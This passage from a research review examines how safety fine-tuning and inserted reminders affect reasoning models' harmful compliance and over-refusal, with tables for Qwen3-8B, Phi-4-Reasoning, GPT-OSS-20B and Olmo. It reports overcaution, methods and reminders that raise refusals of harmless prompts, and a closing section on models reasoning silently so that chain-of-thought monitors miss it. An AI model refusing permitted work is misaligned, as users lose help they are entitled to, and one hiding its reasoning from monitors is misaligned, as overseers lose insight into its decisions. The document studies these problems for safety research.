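Ri and colleagues then trained all four models with six published methods. Three of them, STAR-1, SafeKey and RAPO, are described in detail above. ThinkSafe, by Lee and colleagues, fine-tunes a model on safety traces it wrote itself. If the request was harmful, the model wrote the trace after a refusal-style opening. R1-ACT fine-tunes on 959 short traces in which a request is assessed, found harmful and refused. STAIR combines fine-tuning with three rounds of DPO on traces the model produces through a search procedure.

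The table gives harmful compliance followed by over-refusal for three of the models.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% | 47.3% / 38.5% | 26.5% / 44.9% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% / 45.5% | 35.8% / 45.3% | 71.7% / 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% / 28.0% | 52.7% / 33.5% | 71.0% / 19.4% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% / 37.8% | 53.5% / 39.2% | 54.6% / 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% / 44.6% | 40.8% / 40.8% | 18.8% / 52.3% |
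| RAPO | 34.7% / 35.0% | 55.4% / 53.4% | 44.0% / 67.5% |
| STAIR | 53.8% / 45.3% | 47.5% / 38.8% | 26.4% / 68.6% |

No method lowered both harmful compliance and over-refusal in any model. Olmo followed the same pattern as Qwen3-8B. RAPO cut Olmo's harmful compliance from 70.6% to 17.7% but raised its over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.9%.

On Qwen3-8B, some of the methods still taught the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or at least to refuse selectively. RAPO reduced harmful compliance to 34.7%, with 35.0% over-refusal. Refusing at random until over-refusal reached the same level would have reduced harmful compliance only to about 60%. ThinkSafe also did about 20 points better than random refusal, and STAR-1 and SafeKey did about 10 points better. R1-ACT matched random refusal, and STAIR did slightly worse. However, this is an easy test to pass, because a model that only lowered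 its threshold for suspicion would also do better than random refusal.

These results are much less favourable than those the methods' inventors published, partly because of the choice of harmless prompts. Wei and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B still answered 90% of XSTest after RAPO training. XSTest is easy for this model, which refused about 1% of it before training, compared with 6% of one of the harder collections, so the model can become much more suspicious before its XSTest score changes noticeably.

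For harmful prompts, the classifiers vote only on whether the model refused, so an answer that contains nothing dangerous but isn't a refusal may count as harmful compliance. This penalises models that learned to give safe completions.

The strangest result is that STAR-1 and SafeKey raised GPT-OSS-20B's harmful compliance from about a quarter to over 70%. OpenAI had already given this model extensive safety training, and imitating another model's traces may have overwritten part of it. Lee and colleagues saw Qwen3-8B become less safe after SafeChain training, which also imitates another model. The settings may have contributed too, because the researchers used each method's published recipe without tuning it for each model.

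Their STAR-1 runs probably used fewer updates than the original. Five passes over 1,000 examples, in the batches of 256 to 640 that the paper lists, take roughly 8 to 20 updates, whereas Wang and colleagues made 40. The paper also describes the dataset as GPT-4-style explanations for prompts from a single collection, which doesn't match how Wang and colleagues built it, though this may only be an error in the description. More updates might have lowered harmful compliance further, but would hardly have prevented the over-refusal.

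### Training on a model's own traces and on another's

For re-checking, the more important retest measures how training affected when the model decides. Ri and colleagues repeated the first-token probe and the sentence test on the trained models, and the results differed depending on who wrote the training traces.

| Source of the traces | Methods | Early readability | Changes of stance | Changes with an effect |
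|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself (on-policy) | ThinkSafe, STAIR | About the same | Fewer | Fewer |
| Another model (off-policy) | STAR-1, SafeKey | AUROC lower by 0.11 | Fewer | About the same |

After on-policy training, the outcome could be predicted at the first token as well as before, and the trace contained less wavering of either kind. ThinkSafe's training method may explain this, because its traces for harmful requests follow a refusal-style opening, so the model practises deciding at once and then following through.

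After off-policy training, the probe predicted the outcome less well at the start, but the number of effective changes did not rise, so the probe's lower score does not establish that the decision had moved into the trace. The decision may have moved by only a sentence or two, into the kind of opening that models learn from STAR-1's examples. Imitating unfamiliar traces could also make a model less consistent, which would lower the probe's score even if thinking had no more influence than before. Repeating the continuation test on the trained models would help separate these explanations, but the paper gives continuation variance only for the untrained ones.

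Each group has only two methods, so the split may also come from something other than the source of the traces. STAIR is the only one of the four that uses preference optimisation, and STAR-1 and SafeKey share most of their data.

### Reminders inserted while the model thinks

If trained models seldom reconsider on their own, an operator can interrupt their reasoning. Ri and colleagues tested three methods that add safety text to the trace without changing the model's weights.

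The version of SafePath tested starts every trace with "Let's think about safety first." Progressive self-reflection pauses the model every 32 tokens and asks it whether the text so far is harmful. If the model says yes, the software deletes the last 32 tokens and the model rewrites them. When the model seems confident in its line of reasoning, SafeRemind inserts a sentence that asks whether the request involves harmful content.

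The table again gives harmful compliance followed by over-refusal.

| Model | No reminder | SafePath | Progressive self-reflection | SafeRemind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% | 86.9% / 6.1% | 80.8% / 11.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 30.7% / 49.1% | 38.0% / 43.5% | 32.5% / 44.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 32.7% / 70.6% | 33.3% / 70.4% |
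| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% | 29.8% / 42.7% | 21.3% / 49.2% |

In Phi, all three reminders did worse than random refusal. Refusing at random until over-refusal reached 70% would have cut harmful compliance to about 23%, but the reminders cut it only to 32–33%. They increased refusals of harmless prompts more than refusals of harmful ones.

Self-reflection had no effect on Qwen3-8B. A model that complies because it detects nothing harmful will probably also classify its own text as harmless, so the software deletes nothing.

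The reminders reduced the number of stance changes, or of effective stance changes, in 22 of 24 comparisons. Ri and colleagues say the reminders suppressed what little deliberation there was. At least for SafePath, another possible explanation is that a trace that starts with a safety warning leans towards refusal from the first sentence, which leaves nothing to change later.

The reminders also bear on the claim that visible thinking merely rationalises a finished decision. Five words that the model did not write, placed at the start of the trace, lowered Olmo's harmful compliance by 40 points with the request and the weights unchanged. So the text of the trace influences the outcome, even though the outcome was already highly readable at the first token. The influence here came from the opening of the trace, where the other tests also found it.

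SafeRemind rests on a theory about when a model commits. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, sorted the passages of reasoning traces into questions about safety, safe statements, harmful statements and neutral ones. Questions were common in safe responses and nearly absent from unsafe ones, and they were the likeliest passages to come directly before a safe statement. The researchers then measured the entropy before each passage:

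H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

The sum runs over every possible next token v, and H is low when the model gives one token nearly all the probability. H averaged 1.30 before questions and 1.47 before the other passages. Kim, Jin and colleagues call the points where H is low "decision-locking" and insert their reminders there.

Low entropy means that the next word is predictable, but the outcome may still be open. A stock phrase such as "Wait, let me think again" may be easy to predict at many points in a trace, whether the model goes on to refuse or comply. Regenerating the rest of the trace from these low-entropy points would show whether they are commitment points. The association between questions and safe answers has a similar weakness, since a model that is already likely to refuse may be more likely to raise the question.

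Kim, Jin and colleagues reported far larger gains than the retest found. The share of safe answers to one set of harmful requests rose from 45.0% to 90.5% on the distilled Qwen-7B and from 57.5% to 95.0% on the distilled Llama-8B. The retest used different models, and its jailbreaks were harder to recognise as harmful than the requests in these tests. The original method also triggers a check by comparing the entropy at the end of each line with a fixed threshold, while the retest used sudden drops in entropy relative to the previous few tokens.

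Ghosal and colleagues found that one to three early corrections usually suffice. They tested this by allowing their phrase, "Wait, think safely", only in the first step of the trace, then in the first two, and so on. Allowing later corrections added little, so they infer that the early steps determine the direction of the rest. But every version of the test allowed the phrase in the first step, so the test can't show that a correction made only in later steps would fail.

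Without the phrase, the models stayed below the safety threshold even when the researchers sampled up to 20 candidates for the next reasoning step and kept the one that scored safest, because safe continuations were too improbable for sampling to find. When the phrase was added, two candidates could be enough. Phrases that called for a second look without mentioning safety, such as "Wait, think again", did not work.

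A second look alone was therefore not enough, and the model needed a phrase that specified what to look for. Such a phrase may prompt a fresh judgement, or it may work like an instruction to refuse. Ghosal and colleagues use scores on mathematical tasks to show preserved ability, but distinguishing these two possibilities calls for harmless prompts that look harmful. Their method does have one advantage over SafePath here. It intervenes only on steps that look unsafe, so most harmless requests should pass without a reminder.

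### Clear requests, hard requests and untested methods

Deciding early is a problem when a request requires reasoning and the model decides before doing it, but as Ri and colleagues accept, it is fine when the request is clear.

Thinking may matter more in such cases. Ri and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of ordinary reasoning problems, by Boppana and colleagues and by Cox and colleagues. In both, a probe could often read the final answer from the first few tokens on easy questions, but did much worse on hard ones. How early the answer can be read therefore depends on the task as well as the model. Ri's prompts are difficult in that models often get them wrong, but a jailbreak can fool a model in its first sentence without requiring a long calculation. The circled letters that RECAP's model had to decode are closer to a hard reasoning problem. A test could show whether the same pattern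 holds for refusals by sorting safety prompts by how much working they require and measuring the commitment point for each group.

The conclusions are also limited by the size of the models tested. The largest in the main tests has 20 billion parameters, while the leading commercial models are probably much larger and have had different safety training. Ri and colleagues cite earlier work in which scale alone did not make refusals reliable. That is a reason for caution about larger models, but it does not measure when they decide.

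More important for re-check training, the retests left out the methods that focus most on the later part of the trace: RECAP, Self-ReSET, SEAR, and Zhang's reset token and its successors. STAR-1, R1-ACT, SafeKey and RAPO mainly teach a model to judge a request near the start, so an early decision is close to the intended result. The strongest results for the omitted methods came from the kind of experiment that Ri's argument requires, such as having trained and untrained models continue the same unsafe text, and Ri's findings don't contradict those results.

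Ri and colleagues hope that future training will reward deliberation that affects the answer, since the effective changes of stance they found were rare but almost always moved the answers in the direction that fit the text. Using their own measurement as the reward would take a lot of compute, because scoring a single change requires 200 extra answers. The target would also need to be chosen carefully, because a change of stance that moves the answer towards refusal is an improvement for a burglary request but a mistake when someone is locked out of their own house.

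### Reasoning that a model does not write down

Labels on sentences can capture only the reasoning that a model writes. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let an overseer catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Its accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached only about 6 minutes, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Recognising a disguised burglary request should take much less unwritten work than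 that. If a model can do such work silently, it may have checked safety without writing a check in the trace, or may have already decided before writing a check halfway through.

The trend may continue as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over what its trace contains. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

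Regenerating a trace from different points would still work on such a model, because the method counts answers and doesn't rely on the model's stated reasons. It could find the sentence after which the outcome stops changing, but if the model had reasoned silently, that sentence might be about something else.
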